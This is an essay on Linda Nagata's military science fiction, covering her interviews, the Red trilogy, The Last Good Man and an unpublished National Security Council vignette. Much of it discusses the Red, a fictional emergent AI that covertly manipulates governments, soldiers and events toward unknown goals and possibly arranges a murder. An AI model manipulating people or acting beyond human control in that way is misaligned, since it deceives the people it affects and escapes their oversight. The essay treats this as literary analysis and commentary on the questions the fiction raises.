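# Linda Nagata on Military AI, Surveillance and the Ideas behind the Red

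## Linda Nagata, the novels, and where she has discussed them

Linda Nagata is an American science fiction and fantasy writer who lives on Maui, Hawaii. She has published more than twenty novels since 1995, and four of them deal closely with artificial intelligence and war. The Red trilogy (2013–2015) follows an American infantry officer caught up with the Red, an AI spread through the world's networks that manipulates people and events toward goals nobody knows. *The Last Good Man* (2017) is about a private military company whose people fight alongside autonomous machines. All four are set a few years in the future and use technology that exists or that researchers are working on. Nagata has also discussed the ideas behind these books in blog posts, interviews and a few essays, most of them from 2012 to 2017.

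### Career

Born in San Diego in 1960, Nagata moved to Hawaii as a child and studied zoology at the University of Hawaii at Manoa. She recalls in *About Me* that she left for Maui the day after graduating, and she has lived there ever since. In a 2012 *Author Spotlight* interview for Lightspeed, a magazine that has published several of her stories, she called a biochemistry course in her last semester "revelatory" because in it she learned the mechanisms behind the physiology and ecology she had already studied. When nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) became a buzzword, she looked at it "mostly as a means toward designed life."

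Her first novel, *The Bohr Maker* (1995), came out of that interest and K. Eric Drexler's nonfiction book *Engines of Creation*, she told Schneider in *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata* (2017). In the novel, stolen, illegal nanotechnology escapes into the slums of a future Earth. It won a Locus Award for best first novel, and she wrote three more books in the same series by 1998. *Limit of Vision* (2001) is about runaway biotechnology. SF Encyclopedia's *Nagata, Linda* describes the tiny artifacts in that book as forming a "non-conscious Hive Mind," so her fiction included something like a distributed intelligence without awareness more than a decade before the Red.

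Her books went out of print despite good reviews and a Nebula Award for the novella "Goddesses." From 2000 to 2008 she worked full time as a web programmer and wrote very little fiction. That job ended with the recession. In late 2010 she began turning her old novels into ebooks, which her web skills made easy, and by 2011 she was publishing new fantasy novels and selling short stories again. As a programmer she built database-driven websites, which doesn't suggest much AI expertise. When Lightspeed asked how the work had influenced her writing, she said she didn't think it had, at least not in any direct way.

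### Publication and plots

Nagata released *The Red: First Light* in March 2013 through her own company, Mythic Island Press. She told Jurado and Odo in *Interview with Linda Nagata* (2014) that she had never submitted it to a traditional publisher. She hired an editor, Judith Tarr, who sent the manuscript back with more than 700 comments. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, Nagata remembered being "devastated, and intermittently furious," and then adding around 10,000 words.

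In February 2014 the novel became the first self-published book to reach the shortlist for the Nebula novel award, which members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America vote on. Nearly every later profile of her repeats this claim, but Nagata (2014), in *2013 Nebula Nominee*, reported it as the consensus on Twitter and added that she hadn't done the research. She had planned to publish the sequel herself that May, but her agent persuaded her to try for a traditional contract. Saga Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published *The Red* in June 2015, *The Trials* in August and *Going Dark* in November. According to *Mission Complete*, her interview with Liptak, the changes to the first book were minimal, so her remarks from 2013 apply to either edition. She then returned to self-publishing with *The Last Good Man*, released on June 20, 2017.

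*First Light* opens in the African Sahel, where Lieutenant James Shelley leads a small squad of soldiers. They wear exoskeletons and mood-regulating skullcaps, and Shelley's eye implants label people and targets. A handler codenamed Delphi watches the squad's sensor feeds from far away and advises him. He also gets sudden warnings of danger, accurate enough that he wonders whether God is speaking to him. He loses both legs in an attack he seems to have known was coming, and the Army fits him with experimental prosthetics. Then, on Coma Day, nuclear weapons go off across the United States, targeting communications networks because the very rich person who ordered the attack wants to destroy the Red. Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016), which summarizes all three novels, reads Shelley as someone the Red has picked to carry out its plans.

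In *The Trials*, Shelley's squad faces a court-martial for delivering an American citizen to a foreign court, then hunts for the remaining nuclear warheads. In *Going Dark*, he belongs to a secret unit that the Red directs to head off threats to human survival. The Red is fallible; people can fool it, and parts of it may work against each other. It might have started as a marketing program. The trilogy never explains the Red's ultimate goal, which the Lightspeed review counts as a flaw.

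*The Last Good Man* is set in a different world from the trilogy, without the Red. True Brighton, a 49-year-old Army veteran and mother, left the service when robotic helicopters made her training as a pilot obsolete. She now works for Requisite Operations, a private military company founded by Lincoln Han, a former Special Operations soldier. On a mission to rescue a kidnapped doctor, True finds a link to the death of her son Diego, a soldier whose captors tortured him to death eight years earlier. She relies on machines in her search for the truth. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Last Good Man* (2017), mentions autonomous helicopters, robots shaped like animals and an insect-like "origami army." Letson (2017), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Last Good Man by Linda Nagata*, saw variations on the trilogy's themes, with less about shifting loyalties and more about how advancing technology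 affects combat and the people who carry it out.

### Two short stories behind the trilogy

The Red first appeared in "Nightside on Callisto," a story about four elderly women soldiers on a moon of Jupiter, which Lightspeed published in May 2012. The Red is their enemy, though it shows itself only through its influence on events. Nagata wanted to set a story among Jupiter's moons ("No other reason," she wrote later) and kept adding ideas until she had a story. She hadn't planned to write about AI. She told Lightspeed that "The Red was born in the writing of this story," as an "if this goes on" extension of some current trends, which she didn't name. She suspected that she had the seed of her next hard science fiction novel and started a file on it.

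Nagata first wrote about the novel's hero, James Shelley, in the story "Through Your Eyes." On her blog, in *For the curious*, Nagata (2013) gave the story's theme as technology and civil rights. She meant it to stand alone, but after finishing it she kept wondering what would happen to Shelley next. A background detail in the story gave her the answer: he was going to end up in the Army. *Asimov's* published the story in its April/May 2013 issue, at about the same time as the novel came out, although she had written the story first.

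In a post dated February 26, 2013, on *The Red* (a page of her blog, not the novel), Nagata (2013) explains that she combined the world of "Through Your Eyes" with the idea from "Nightside on Callisto", which had been in the back of her mind. According to another post on the page, she finished the first draft in about September 2012, a few months after "Nightside on Callisto" came out.

The post matters because Nagata's later accounts tend to leave out the AI. When Neal, in *The beauty of a good read*, asked her in 2013 what had inspired the book, she talked about Shelley, and she did the same with Liptak two years later. She had the AI first, or at least had it in print first, and already planned to use it in a novel, but readers who know only those interviews could easily conclude that the novel began as a soldier's story and the AI was added later.

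### Where she has discussed the books

Nagata's blog, at Hahví.net, is the closest thing to a continuous record. She has said that she posts irregularly, and most of what she wrote there about these novels is news: covers, release dates, reviews and links. Its posts are dated, so the blog is the best source for when things happened, but it contains less about her views on AI or war.

The written interviews hold more. Those that survive as full text are:

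- three Lightspeed *Author Spotlights*: the 2012 one on "Nightside on Callisto," one from 2014 on "Codename: Delphi," a story told from the handler's side, and one from 2015 on a fantasy story, in which she explains what draws her to military fiction
- Neal's interview from 2013 and Jurado and Odo's from April 2014
- Liptak's, from November 2015, which covers the whole trilogy
- Schneider's, from April 2017, and the very short one in The Big Thrill's *The Last Good Man by Linda Nagata* (2017), from that June
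- Browning's *5 Questions for Linda Nagata*, from about 2021

Other interviews survive only in part. In *Archive for the 'Interviews' Category*, Nagata (2016) quotes one answer about the meaning of "artificial intelligence" from a 2015 interview with the website SF Signal. The archive gives only a link to a second SF Signal interview from the same year, which she considered one of her better ones. Nagata (2014) writes in *Locus Subscribers* that the trade magazine *Locus* interviewed her in November 2014 and put excerpts online.

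Podcasts are harder to use. Nagata appeared on *The Functional Nerds* in May 2014 and discussed *The Last Good Man* on the New Books Network in July 2017. Nagata (2017) links to the latter discussion in *Spoonbenders by Daryl Gregory*, a blog page covering that whole summer. The Incomparable's *Fun with C4, AI and QRF's!* is 59 minutes of audio with show notes but no transcript. Its title suggests that it discusses AI, but anyone who wants to quote it will have to listen.

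The Reddit session was in the autumn of 2015, shortly before *Going Dark* came out, and a readable copy exists. Nagata introduced her novel there as being about artificial intelligence and the use of technology in warfare. Much of the conversation was about self-publishing, sequels, film rights and hiking. She also did two live sessions for the science fiction site io9, in 2014 and June 2016. The announcement of the first, Gizmodo's *Nebula-nominated author Linda Nagata is here to answer questions!*, is still online, but there are no questions or answers under it.

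Nagata also wrote guest essays for other sites. *It's time to start reading hard science fiction again*, written for io9, survives as text and defends the branch of the genre that tries to keep its technology plausible. Her two essays for *The Last Good Man* ran on successive days in June 2017. One appeared in the Big Idea series, in which the novelist John Scalzi lets other authors explain the thinking behind a new book. The other, "Five Things I Learned Writing The Last Good Man," was for the writer Chuck Wendig's site. Nagata (2017), in *Friday News Roundup*, links to both, with a line of description for each. She called the big idea "not-exactly-market-savvy" and recommended the Wendig piece for its insights into the writing process. These descriptions are too brief to support an account of her views.

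### How to weigh it

Almost all of this material exists because Nagata had a book to sell, and she was unusually open about that. In the weeks before *The Last Good Man* came out, she published running totals of its preorders in *Tracking Preorders* (Nagata, 2017). By June 16 there were 542, from which she expected to earn $2,415. By August she was writing that she spent too much time worrying about publicity. Promoting a book doesn't make her remarks insincere, but it did affect what she discussed. Interviewers asked about the new book, she avoided spoilers, and a question about AI or war usually got one paragraph before the conversation moved on. The interviewers were also friendly. Neal knew her personally, and Liptak, who interviewed her twice, had reviewed her novels and co-edited an anthology that included one of her stories.

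Her recollections of how she works aren't always consistent either. In 2014 she told Jurado and Odo that she used to insist on knowing a story's end in advance, that this had "all changed," and that she had written *The Trials* with no clear idea of how it would finish. On Reddit a year later she said she insists on having an ending before she starts. Her accounts of how *The Last Good Man* began differ less and could both be true. In 2017 she described starting from a private military company and a middle-aged heroine, and around 2021 she told Browning that the book grew out of an interest in autonomous weapons. Where two accounts disagree, the one she gave closer to the time of writing probably deserves more trust.

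It is easy to mistake a character's opinion for Nagata's. Shelley narrates *First Light*, and a line the book is known for, "There needs to be a war going on somewhere," is his. Nagata herself told Neal that one of her themes was "the apparent determination of the American government to be forever at war." The two views are related, but Shelley makes an unqualified claim about how the world works, while Nagata complains about one government and qualifies her complaint with "apparent."

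Even in interviews, she often answers questions about the real world by talking about her fiction. When Neal asked what concerned her "as a citizen" about a more connected world, she began with the background of the novel. When Liptak asked whether people would come to see AI systems as deities, she replied, "Some might. Who knows?" and went on to talk about Shelley's agnostic upbringing. These answers are good evidence of what she wanted the fiction to do, but weaker evidence of what she expected to happen.

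Cover copy needs similar care. Nagata published *First Light* herself and wrote its back cover, which mentions a "for-profit war manufactured by the defense industry," but that phrase describes Shelley's war and was written to sell the book. The text she posted for *The Trials* in 2014 calls the Red a "rogue AI." The SF Encyclopedia more cautiously calls it "possibly a sentient AI," which is the encyclopedia's judgment rather than hers.

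## Her view of AI: powerful without being conscious

In 2015, while Saga Press was publishing the Red trilogy, Nagata explained to two interviewers what she meant by artificial intelligence. The first was Paul Weimer of SF Signal, and she reproduced part of her answer to him on her blog (Nagata, 2015, *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle*). She thought the term was a problem because it meant different things to different people. In science fiction it usually meant a complex program that "becomes self-aware and begins to act like a human," and so becomes "a pain in the ass." She didn't consider that a very useful transformation "from a practical perspective."

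About three months later, Liptak asked her why AI was so popular in fiction. She replied that people will probably never meet intelligent aliens, so a home-grown nonhuman intelligence is naturally fascinating. She also brought up plausibility, saying that "strong" AI, "the classic, conscious entity," seemed as far away as ever. But people had begun to encounter systems that were "not conscious, but still very clever," and she thought it natural for storytellers to ask where those might lead.

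Together, the two answers suggest a good argument about which AI is worth writing about, though neither is a worked-out theory. To have power over people, a machine needs information about them, a way to reach them, and a way to tell which of its attempts worked. It doesn't need to be conscious. Ordinary commercial software met all three requirements by 2015. Conscious machines didn't exist, and nobody had an obvious reason to build one, since a program that starts behaving like a person may well stop doing its job. A writer who wants to stay plausible should therefore write about clever systems that aren't conscious. Nagata made the points about clever systems and usefulness. The account of what power requires is a reconstruction, although the Red fits it well.

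The point about usefulness is the weaker part of her argument. Nobody asked for the Red either, and it is a pain to the characters who want to run their own lives. If an AI can arise by accident, it doesn't matter much whether anyone would have wanted it. The chatbots of 2025–2026 also show that acting like a human is commercially useful, whether or not they are conscious.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), the novelist Max Gladstone starts from the same existing systems but describes the AI of the time as "cognitive exoskeletons". People point a complex system at a problem, such as winning a game of Go, and let it work, so the machine helps them pursue what they already want. In Nagata's trilogy, the users no longer know what the machine is pursuing, or whether their own wishes are part of it. Liptak compared the Red to the television series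 *Person of Interest*, in which, according to io9's *Forget Skynet*, an AI takes over without most people knowing that anything is happening.

Nagata kept the Red out of sight from the start. In Lightspeed's *Nightside on Callisto*, the old soldier Jayne thinks of it as bound to Earth, "a relentless tide of information and influence." When the Lightspeed interviewer praised this less-is-more approach, Nagata called it "a personal triumph," because novelists "like to explain stuff." She thought the story needed only a suggested background. So, at least in 2012, she left the Red unexplained for reasons of craft, not as a claim about how real AI would behave.

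### The National Security Council vignette

Nagata's most detailed treatment of a powerful, possibly unconscious AI outside the novels and stories is a very short piece of fiction. Around 2017, someone preparing a strategy paper on future risks and ways government might change invited several writers to contribute vignettes. Nagata was asked for a scene set in the world of the Red and involving the National Security Council, the US President's senior advisers on defense and foreign policy. The project was never published. After the rights came back to her, Nagata (2019) posted the piece as *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red* on January 17, 2019, "for your amusement." She doesn't say who commissioned it or why the project failed, so the post isn't evidence that the US government asked for her advice.

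All the opinions in the vignette belong to its characters or its fictional narration. The council meets because the engineer who built the Coma Day bombs has been murdered in an interrogation room deep inside a high-security facility. The killer, a known dissident who should never have got in, is also dead, apparently by suicide. The President wants to know whether the nuclear arsenals and the White House are just as easy to enter. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, her senior military adviser, suspects "another anomaly," his substitute term for the work of the Red.

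The President asks if she is supposed to believe in "self-aware cyber ghosts." An ethicist on the council answers that self-awareness "isn't required" and that most theories discount it. Adaptive algorithms, programs that adjust themselves according to results, might plausibly explain the Red's activities if they were complex enough. "Goal-seeking behaviors," the Chairman adds. He believes the Red has "intentionality whether self-aware or not" and is manipulating the government toward an unknown goal. The two agree, but the ethicist seems to be trying to make the Red sound less like a ghost, while the Chairman seems to want the President to plan for it as she would for an adversary.

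The narration suggests that the Red might have started as a covert marketing AI, or as a hacking program that a defense contractor designed to search security systems for hidden back doors. Either origin would give the Red part of what it needs, since marketing software learns what gets people to act and a hacking program learns to get through barriers. Neither explains why it would care about a captured bomb-maker.

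The advisers can't explain that either. The Vice President suggests that the Red wanted to silence the engineer, but interrogators had already extracted everything he knew. The ethicist thinks revenge is possible, though it would have no propaganda value, since the government would keep the engineer's capture and death secret. Someone suggests it was a warning. The ethicist wonders if the Red is giving them a chance to improve their security, or to reconsider "what it is we do behind closed doors." The President concludes that the Red may have several goals and that the council may never learn any of them.

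They then discuss what to do about the Red. The Vice President likes the idea of an enemy they could eliminate "without political consequences." The National Security Advisor points out that the Coma Day bombers already tried to destroy it. The Red is so deep in the networks that removing it would mean tearing down the Cloud, and civilization with it. The Chairman would rather treat the Red as the United States treats China and Russia, as a power to spy on, bargain with and prepare against. He wants to anticipate its goals, help it when its actions suit the country and block it when they don't. The ethicist adds that they must study the Red and learn from it.

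The Chairman replies "Roger that," but turns her suggestion into a call for the government to find a way to control or counter the Red as soon as possible, because whoever masters it first "gains a silent backdoor into most of the world." The vignette ends with him saying it is their duty to master it first.

Until then the council has been discussing a safety problem. Something that nobody understands can enter any building and influence any policy, and every country has reason to fear it. Once the Chairman describes the Red as a prize, the greater danger is that another government will control it. Sharing knowledge of the Red would now help a rival, and trying to understand it before using it would mean falling behind. Even removing it would be somewhat less appealing, because the back door would go too. A Chinese or Russian general could make the same speech with the same effect. Nobody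 at the table objects or asks whether the Red might be manipulating this decision too.

The scene ends there, so readers can't tell whether Nagata meant the last line as a warning or as a realistic account of how a general would think. It illustrates well how a race could begin, but she didn't recommend it as a policy.

### AI as a god, and the Earth Day post

The council's officials regard the Red as a security threat. Other characters' attitude is closer to reverence, which is why Liptak asked whether people would come to see AI systems as deities. Nagata gave a noncommittal reply, then explained that she had wanted to acknowledge religion's presence in American society. In the Army, Shelley meets people who take belief seriously and faces life-and-death decisions alongside them. "In his own cynical way," she said, "he's looking for answers." The religious language is therefore part of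 the portrayal of Shelley and his country, not a forecast that people will worship machines.

Later in the same interview, when asked how *Going Dark* came together, she said that science fiction writers are tempted to push events far past plausibility and reach for "an alternate, essentially spiritual dimension." She "did not want to do that." She wanted the last book to stay focused on combat and its toll on a soldier while following the implications of the technology, so revealing the Red to be a god would have gone against her aim for the ending.

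Her 2017 Earth Day post is harder to interpret. Dated April 22 and headed "Earth Day / March For Science," it appears on *Building the Cover* (Nagata, 2017), a blog page that collects several weeks of posts. It consists of a passage from *The Trials* and a NASA photograph of Earth from lunar orbit. In the passage, Shelley is circling the planet in a spacecraft and can't stop looking at it. He thinks that there will only ever be one Earthlike world and that it is fragile. If protecting it takes "the cold manipulations of a fathomless AI," then "so be it," and he is proud to serve as a soldier in that war.

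Nagata labeled the passage as an excerpt and added no comment. She evidently thought it suited the day, and she probably shares the feeling for the planet that takes up most of the quotation. The choice doesn't show that she would accept rule by an AI. The book is fiction, and her blog was mostly promotional that spring. Five days later she apologized to her readers because it felt as if all she had done that year was promote her work. The excerpt would have served as both a holiday greeting and a small advertisement.

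The trilogy also challenges Shelley's pride. In the text for *Going Dark* that Nagata (2015) posted when the book came out, he serves among soldiers who are "enhanced, and controlled, just as he is." By then he believes he has learned "a proper caution" in dealing with the Red. According to a blurb on the reader site Margins, his missions bring him into conflict with Delphi and Jaynie, whom he loves and who are determined to escape the Red's influence. Nagata had published all of this before she posted the Earth Day passage, so she was quoting a view that her story later tests.

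She also wrote the council vignette at roughly the time she chose that passage. If both expressed her opinions, she wanted people to serve the Red and also to master it before the Chinese did. Speaking for herself that month, she was less trusting. She told Schneider that her inspiration was increasingly the real world, with its "incredible onslaught of new technologies and frightening politics," and she listed AI alongside oligarchs and surveillance.

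### Can a system manipulate people without understanding them?

The ethicist's claim that self-awareness isn't required is easy to accept. Some orchids, without any plan, get wasps to pollinate them by imitating female wasps. Software can also influence people in ways nobody planned. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) quotes the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who said that the company gives the most reach to the most extreme ideas although "they didn't set out to do it." Its staff made many separate choices for business reasons, and users ended up with more extreme material.

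The Red does much more than that. Haugen describes a side effect that affects everyone, whereas the murder in the vignette has a particular victim. If the Red arranged it, it had to locate a prisoner whose capture the government never announced, find someone willing to kill him, and get that person past the guards at the right moment. When one way in was closed, it would have had to find another. That takes a working model of people and places, which is a kind of understanding even without awareness. The ethicist's appeal to complex algorithms makes this sound easier than it is.

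Vernor Vinge, another science fiction writer, suggested one way to make it easier. In a Lightspeed interview about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world, he contrasted the classical idea of building one very smart machine with the possibility that the internet and its billions of users could together form a superhuman entity. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles makes a related argument in Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, that agency and cognition are spread across groups of humans and machines. On this view, the Red can rely on humans for the understanding it lacks. A dissident already has a human mind, so the Red may only have to pick the right one and open the doors. It still has to identify that person, but advertising software already does a crude version of this.

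Intention is more difficult. One could credit a system with a goal if it kept reaching the same result by different routes when people got in its way. The Chairman could defend his word "intentionality" on those grounds, without referring to what the Red experiences. But he would need to say what the result is, and the council can't. Unless someone can name the goal, almost any security failure could count as an anomaly, and the Secretary of State can go on blaming the killer. According to the narration, there is abundant evidence for the Red, much of it classified. That may be enough for the story, but a real council would have good reason to side with the Secretary until it saw more.

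When Nagata talks about real technology, she attributes its influence to people. She told Neal that being "linked in" is neither good nor bad in itself, and that what matters is what people do with the technology and whether they let others sway them with it. Facebook, as Haugen describes it, fits that remark better than the Red does, because its managers could have made other choices. The Red is a more extreme case, in which the influence continues and there may be no one to hold responsible.

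### Is "emergent" an explanation?

The vignette's narration calls the Red an emergent AI that may exist "within the bio-inspired computing strata of the Cloud." This gives the Red a possible location and establishes that nobody built it on purpose, but it doesn't explain how a large number of programs, each doing its own job, came to act together over months or years. "Emergent" fairly describes behavior that belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts, but the term needs an explanation of how the parts produce that behavior.

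Nagata knows what such an account looks like from the biochemistry course she praised to Lightspeed. A biochemist can describe many of the steps by which life emerges from molecules, but there is no equivalent account of the Red. The guesses about marketing and hacking software come closest, since a program that keeps whatever works could become very good at influencing people without anyone understanding how. That would explain the Red's growing skill, but not its shift from selling products to averting threats to human survival, as it does in *Going Dark*.

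Nagata's interviews offer a decent defense for not providing a design for the Red. "Science fiction is not predictive," she told Jurado and Odo in 2014. She said harder science fiction asks whether human experience could evolve in a certain direction, and she thought a "maybe" was enough to connect readers to even very distant futures. In a 2015 interview, which she excerpted on her blog, she said that her stories "aren't about the technology" but about characters and how technology affects their lives. By that standard, she only has to make the Red believable enough that a reader cares what it does to Shelley.

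Nagata could also argue from biology, which, as she reminded Jurado and Odo, "is full of examples of organic nanomachines." Living cells do intricate, apparently purposeful work without awareness or a designer, which makes something like the Red harder to dismiss as impossible in principle. But cells evolved through natural selection over billions of years, and she never explains what process produced the Red's abilities, or how it did so within the lifetime of the internet.

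## Her view of war: contractors, machines and constant watching

Nagata left the Red unexplained, but she was specific about the war around it. She told Liptak that in the trilogy, America fights a "perpetual, low-level" war and the extremely wealthy control its government. Some of them are defense contractors "whose business model relies on war." Shelley is a junior officer trying to do his best in a bad situation.

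### War as a business

She didn't spell out how this business works, but the steps are easy to infer. A contractor sells things that a war uses up, such as ammunition, repairs and the labor of people who supply the troops, so its sales end when the war does. It therefore has a reason to spend part of its income on influencing the politicians who decide whether to keep fighting, and each new contract pays for more influence. A war big enough to make voters angry is also bad for business, so the best customer is a government that fights small wars without finishing them, in places most of its voters will never see. This can happen without a conspiracy if the people who profit from a war have more say than the people who fight it.

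Real arms makers can also make large profits in peacetime. A government that fears a rival will buy missiles for decades without firing them, so the manufacturer depends more on the threat of war than on war. The incentive Nagata describes is stronger for companies that guard convoys, feed troops or fly them, because they lose work when the troops come home.

With Liptak, she was describing what she called "the story world." She went further when Neal asked about her concerns as a citizen. She said the novel's background involves "the corruption of representative democracy," in which influence peddling produces policies that benefit the powerful and leaves most people as pawns. "Sound familiar?" she added, implying that real politics resembled the book. She also mentioned Lawrence Lessig's nonfiction book *Republic, Lost*, which she said "seemed to back up some of the extrapolations" in the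 novel. She read it while revising, so it can't have been the source of her premise. Lessig writes mainly about Congress's dependence on campaign donors, which is more relevant to how companies get influence than to whether defense contractors use it to prolong wars.

Nagata's plainest comment on actual policy is a parenthetical remark in a blog post from August 2017. She recommended David A. Graham's article "Are Mercenaries Really a Cheaper Way of War?" and said its answer was "almost certainly 'no.'" That summer Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, was urging the Trump administration to hand much of the war in Afghanistan to contractors, arguing that it would save money. If Nagata was right about the cost, that is a good argument against hiring them. In the world of the trilogy, that argument would have little effect, because the government's expense is the contractors'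 income and the contractors help make the decision.

She may have said more in *Linda Nagata (a.k.a. the Drone Samurai)*, a Skiffy and Fanty podcast about *First Light* that runs for about an hour and a half. The notes list the military-industrial complex among the topics, but there is no transcript.

*The Last Good Man* presents contractors more favorably. In the opening scene, which Nagata posted on her blog before publication, a Seattle businessman named Yusri Atwan asks Requisite Operations to rescue his daughter, the kidnapped doctor. He can raise $600,000 in two business days, which is all he has, and he knows it isn't enough. Lincoln Han tells him that the company can't help pay a ransom because its federal license requires it to follow the government's policy against ransoms, but the license doesn't rule out a rescue. According to Letson, Lincoln believes that where "no legitimate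 government exists," hiring a private company is the only realistic option. The novel's companies have a legally binding code of conduct, which "black hat" outfits ignore.

Few readers of that scene would want the company to turn the father away. But he is still a customer, and a poorer father would have less to offer. The two pictures of contractors are also compatible, because Requisite Operations gets its work from failed states and ungoverned territory, and the trilogy's endless small wars would produce plenty of both.

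### The handler's side

In *First Light*, Shelley serves in a Linked Combat Squad. Neal describes his service as a form of indentured servitude for an act of civil disobedience. The soldiers call their exoskeletons "dead sisters" and their surveillance drones "angels." Because Shelley narrates, readers know his handler, Delphi, only as a voice. Nagata told Lightspeed in 2014 that she wrote "Codename: Delphi" to get inside the head of someone for whom war is "physically remote, but very, very real."

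In Nagata's *Codename: Delphi*, Karin Larsen works from a chair in a small room five thousand miles from the fighting. She advises officers, whom she calls clients, and her screen shows a set of color-coded windows for each one. Lieutenant Valdez is leading a squad through the alleys of a desert city, Lieutenant Deng wants a helicopter for a wounded soldier, and Lieutenant Holder is waiting to ambush an arms shipment. Palm-sized drones called seekers fly ahead of Valdez's squad with cameras, microphones and chemical sensors, and a map shows each soldier's position and condition. A battle AI monitors the same video and flags anything suspicious.

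Much of Karin's job is triage. She tells Deng to stand by, since asking again won't bring the helicopter any sooner, and the wait lasts more than forty minutes. Karin is six hours into her shift and has had one ten-minute break when another handler panics and walks out. Her supervisor gives her one of that handler's clients, Shelley, whose squad is in the middle of a firefight with a larger and better-armed force.

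In the interview, Nagata distinguished sharply between a handler and a drone pilot. A pilot has direct control over what happens in the field but isn't personally vulnerable. A handler is an adviser and researcher, "always peripheral to the decisions of the soldier." The distinction is less clear in the story. Karin spots someone on a roof, sends a seeker closer, sees a rifle aimed at Valdez and tells her to shoot to kill. Valdez protests that the target is a kid. The AI estimates his age at fourteen, and Karin tells her again to take the shot. The boy fires first and hits Valdez in the shoulder, but her armor stops the bullet.

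Later, Karin breaks protocol to tell one of Shelley's soldiers directly what to shoot at, and she tells Shelley when to run and when to drop. He aims his grenade launcher, and the AI fires it once the angle is right. Shelley has chosen the target, so the launcher isn't an autonomous weapon, but he no longer pulls the trigger himself. The officers can still refuse advice, as Shelley does when Karin tells him to retreat, but in the few seconds that matter most, the person with the best view makes many of the decisions.

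Karin works at a distance from the soldiers but still cares about them. She took the job to pay off a student loan and has built up savings, but she has nightmares about seeing an ambush and being unable to warn anyone. Nagata told Lightspeed that the danger is that handlers will become too attached, because they hear the emotion in soldiers' voices, and that codenames help keep the relationship formal. She thought a drone pilot's reaction probably depended more on personality and the unit's attitude than on distance alone.

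The interviewer then asked if she worried about remote decision-makers treating war as a game. Nagata replied that everyone's conduct should be open to scrutiny "on some level," but asked how much emotional weight people who fight should have to bear. The US Army had looked into treatments given right after combat to reduce later post-traumatic stress. She didn't consider such treatment desensitization, though she conceded someone could argue it was.

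In November 2015 the Atlantic Council (2015), a Washington think tank, reprinted the story in a collection from its Art of Future Warfare project. Martin Dempsey, who had just retired as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote the introduction. The story probably appealed to people who plan for war because Nagata invented a job and then worked out how it might fail, with too many clients for each handler and no good plan for a handler who quits during a battle.

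### What the data can do

When Lightspeed asked if combat was likely to develop in this direction, Nagata called it "a possibility." "Information is power," she said, but with the "hugely important" condition that the lines of communication must be reliable and secure.

An eavesdropper could learn everything Karin knows about a squad. The data lets her find a tripwire six meters ahead of Valdez and confirm that the bullet didn't get through Valdez's armor. An enemy with access to the same feeds would know where every soldier was, which ones were hurt, and that Shelley had two programmable grenades and a tenth of his ammunition left. Jamming, which Nagata has discussed on her blog, would only cut the squad off. Someone who secretly altered the data could do more harm by erasing the tripwire from the display or marking a friendly soldier as a target.

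Even without an intruder, whoever chooses what soldiers see on their visors has some control over what they do, because they act on what is displayed. Karin makes a man on a roof a target by drawing a highlight around him. In the novels the Army has more control, because Shelley's skullcap regulates his mood. The Red exploits the same dependence on networks. Nagata told Liptak that Shelley's unit, like most cutting-edge developments, had "unanticipated vulnerabilities."

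Better encryption would keep strangers out of the soldiers' equipment, but not a commander or contractor with authorized access. Turning the equipment off would protect the soldiers from both and would also leave them with no one to warn them, which is what Karin dreads.

The people on the other side have even less say over what the system collects. When the boy on the roof escapes, Karin assures Valdez that the boy's biometric identification is on file: "You can hunt him down later." A police force could use a record like that in the same way, and Nagata's interest in the subject did begin with civilian life. Before she put Shelley in the Army, she wrote "Through Your Eyes," a story whose theme she described as technology and civil rights. Its subject is close to the novel's, since a citizen and a soldier both carry devices that record them and neither controls who will use the record. Nagata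 acknowledged in February 2013 that the story and the novel might seem "wildly different in theme" at first, and explained that life sometimes takes people where they least expect to go.

She has said less about surveillance than about war. Her main remark on it is a list she gave Schneider in 2017 of things that had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier: "Robotics, big data, AI, oligarchs, surveillance on and off line, smart phones." Oligarchs are the only item that isn't a technology or a use of one. By including them, she treated the trilogy's political premise, like its equipment, as part of the present.

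### From enhanced soldiers to machines

The trilogy's technology keeps soldiers fighting. When Shelley loses his legs, the Army gives him better ones and sends him back. Lincoln Han in *The Last Good Man* also has prosthetics, an eye and a hand, but as Letson notes, his injuries have confined him to planning and administration. The book has no powered armor and no drugs or implants to improve a soldier's brain. Its new technology is mostly machines that can go in a soldier's place.

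True Brighton has already lost her work as a pilot to robotic helicopters. Her new employer uses robotics, big data and AI to "augment" its veterans, according to the back-cover text that Nagata posted in June 2017. This kind of technology ended her first career and now supports her second, which may not last either. Letson considers this the central tension of the novel. True and Lincoln believe in professionalism, loyalty and sacrifice, and they can see that faster, cheaper machines will leave less room for people with those values.

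Letson also suggests that automation takes over the Red's role as the impersonal force that upsets everyone's plans. The comparison works up to a point, but the Red has its own agenda and opposes the trilogy's arms-business oligarchs, the "dragons." The machines in *The Last Good Man* do what their controllers want, "without fear or hesitation or subtlety of judgment," in his words. Someone sends these machines out, even if that person is far from the result, whereas there may be nobody answerable for the Red.

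Other reviewers focused on who gets hurt. The novelist Jeffrey Carver observed in Starrigger's *More Fine Reading* that the machines take most of the shots while "humans continue to do the bleeding and dying." Paul Weimer wrote in a review for Barnes & Noble that the book raised questions about what such warfare would mean for people in the Third World.

Nagata summed up her view in an interview with The Big Thrill, saying that technology is often "a two-edged sword" and that armed autonomous robots are "poised to change the balance of both risk and power in warfare." She didn't elaborate, but if one side sends machines, the risk of getting hurt falls mainly on the other side and on civilians who live where the fighting happens. Machines could also shift power by changing who is able to fight. An army of people takes years to recruit and train, whereas anyone with enough money might be able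 to buy an army of machines.

Nagata wrote a third guest piece on the novel, after the essays for Scalzi and Wendig, about a technical change that made the story come alive. It was for the novelist Marie Brennan. She also recommended Andrew Apostolou's article "Get Ready for the Silicon Military" on the real-world technology and ethics.

### Wouldn't machines save lives?

Nagata's fiction makes a strong case for sending machines instead of soldiers. Deng's soldier wouldn't be lying wounded in the grass, waiting for a helicopter. True's son Diego wouldn't have died under torture, because a captured robot can't suffer. Using machines might even save some enemy lives. Karin wants the boy on the roof dead because he is about to shoot Valdez. If the seekers had been alone in that alley, he could have fired at them without endangering anyone, and nobody would have needed to kill him.

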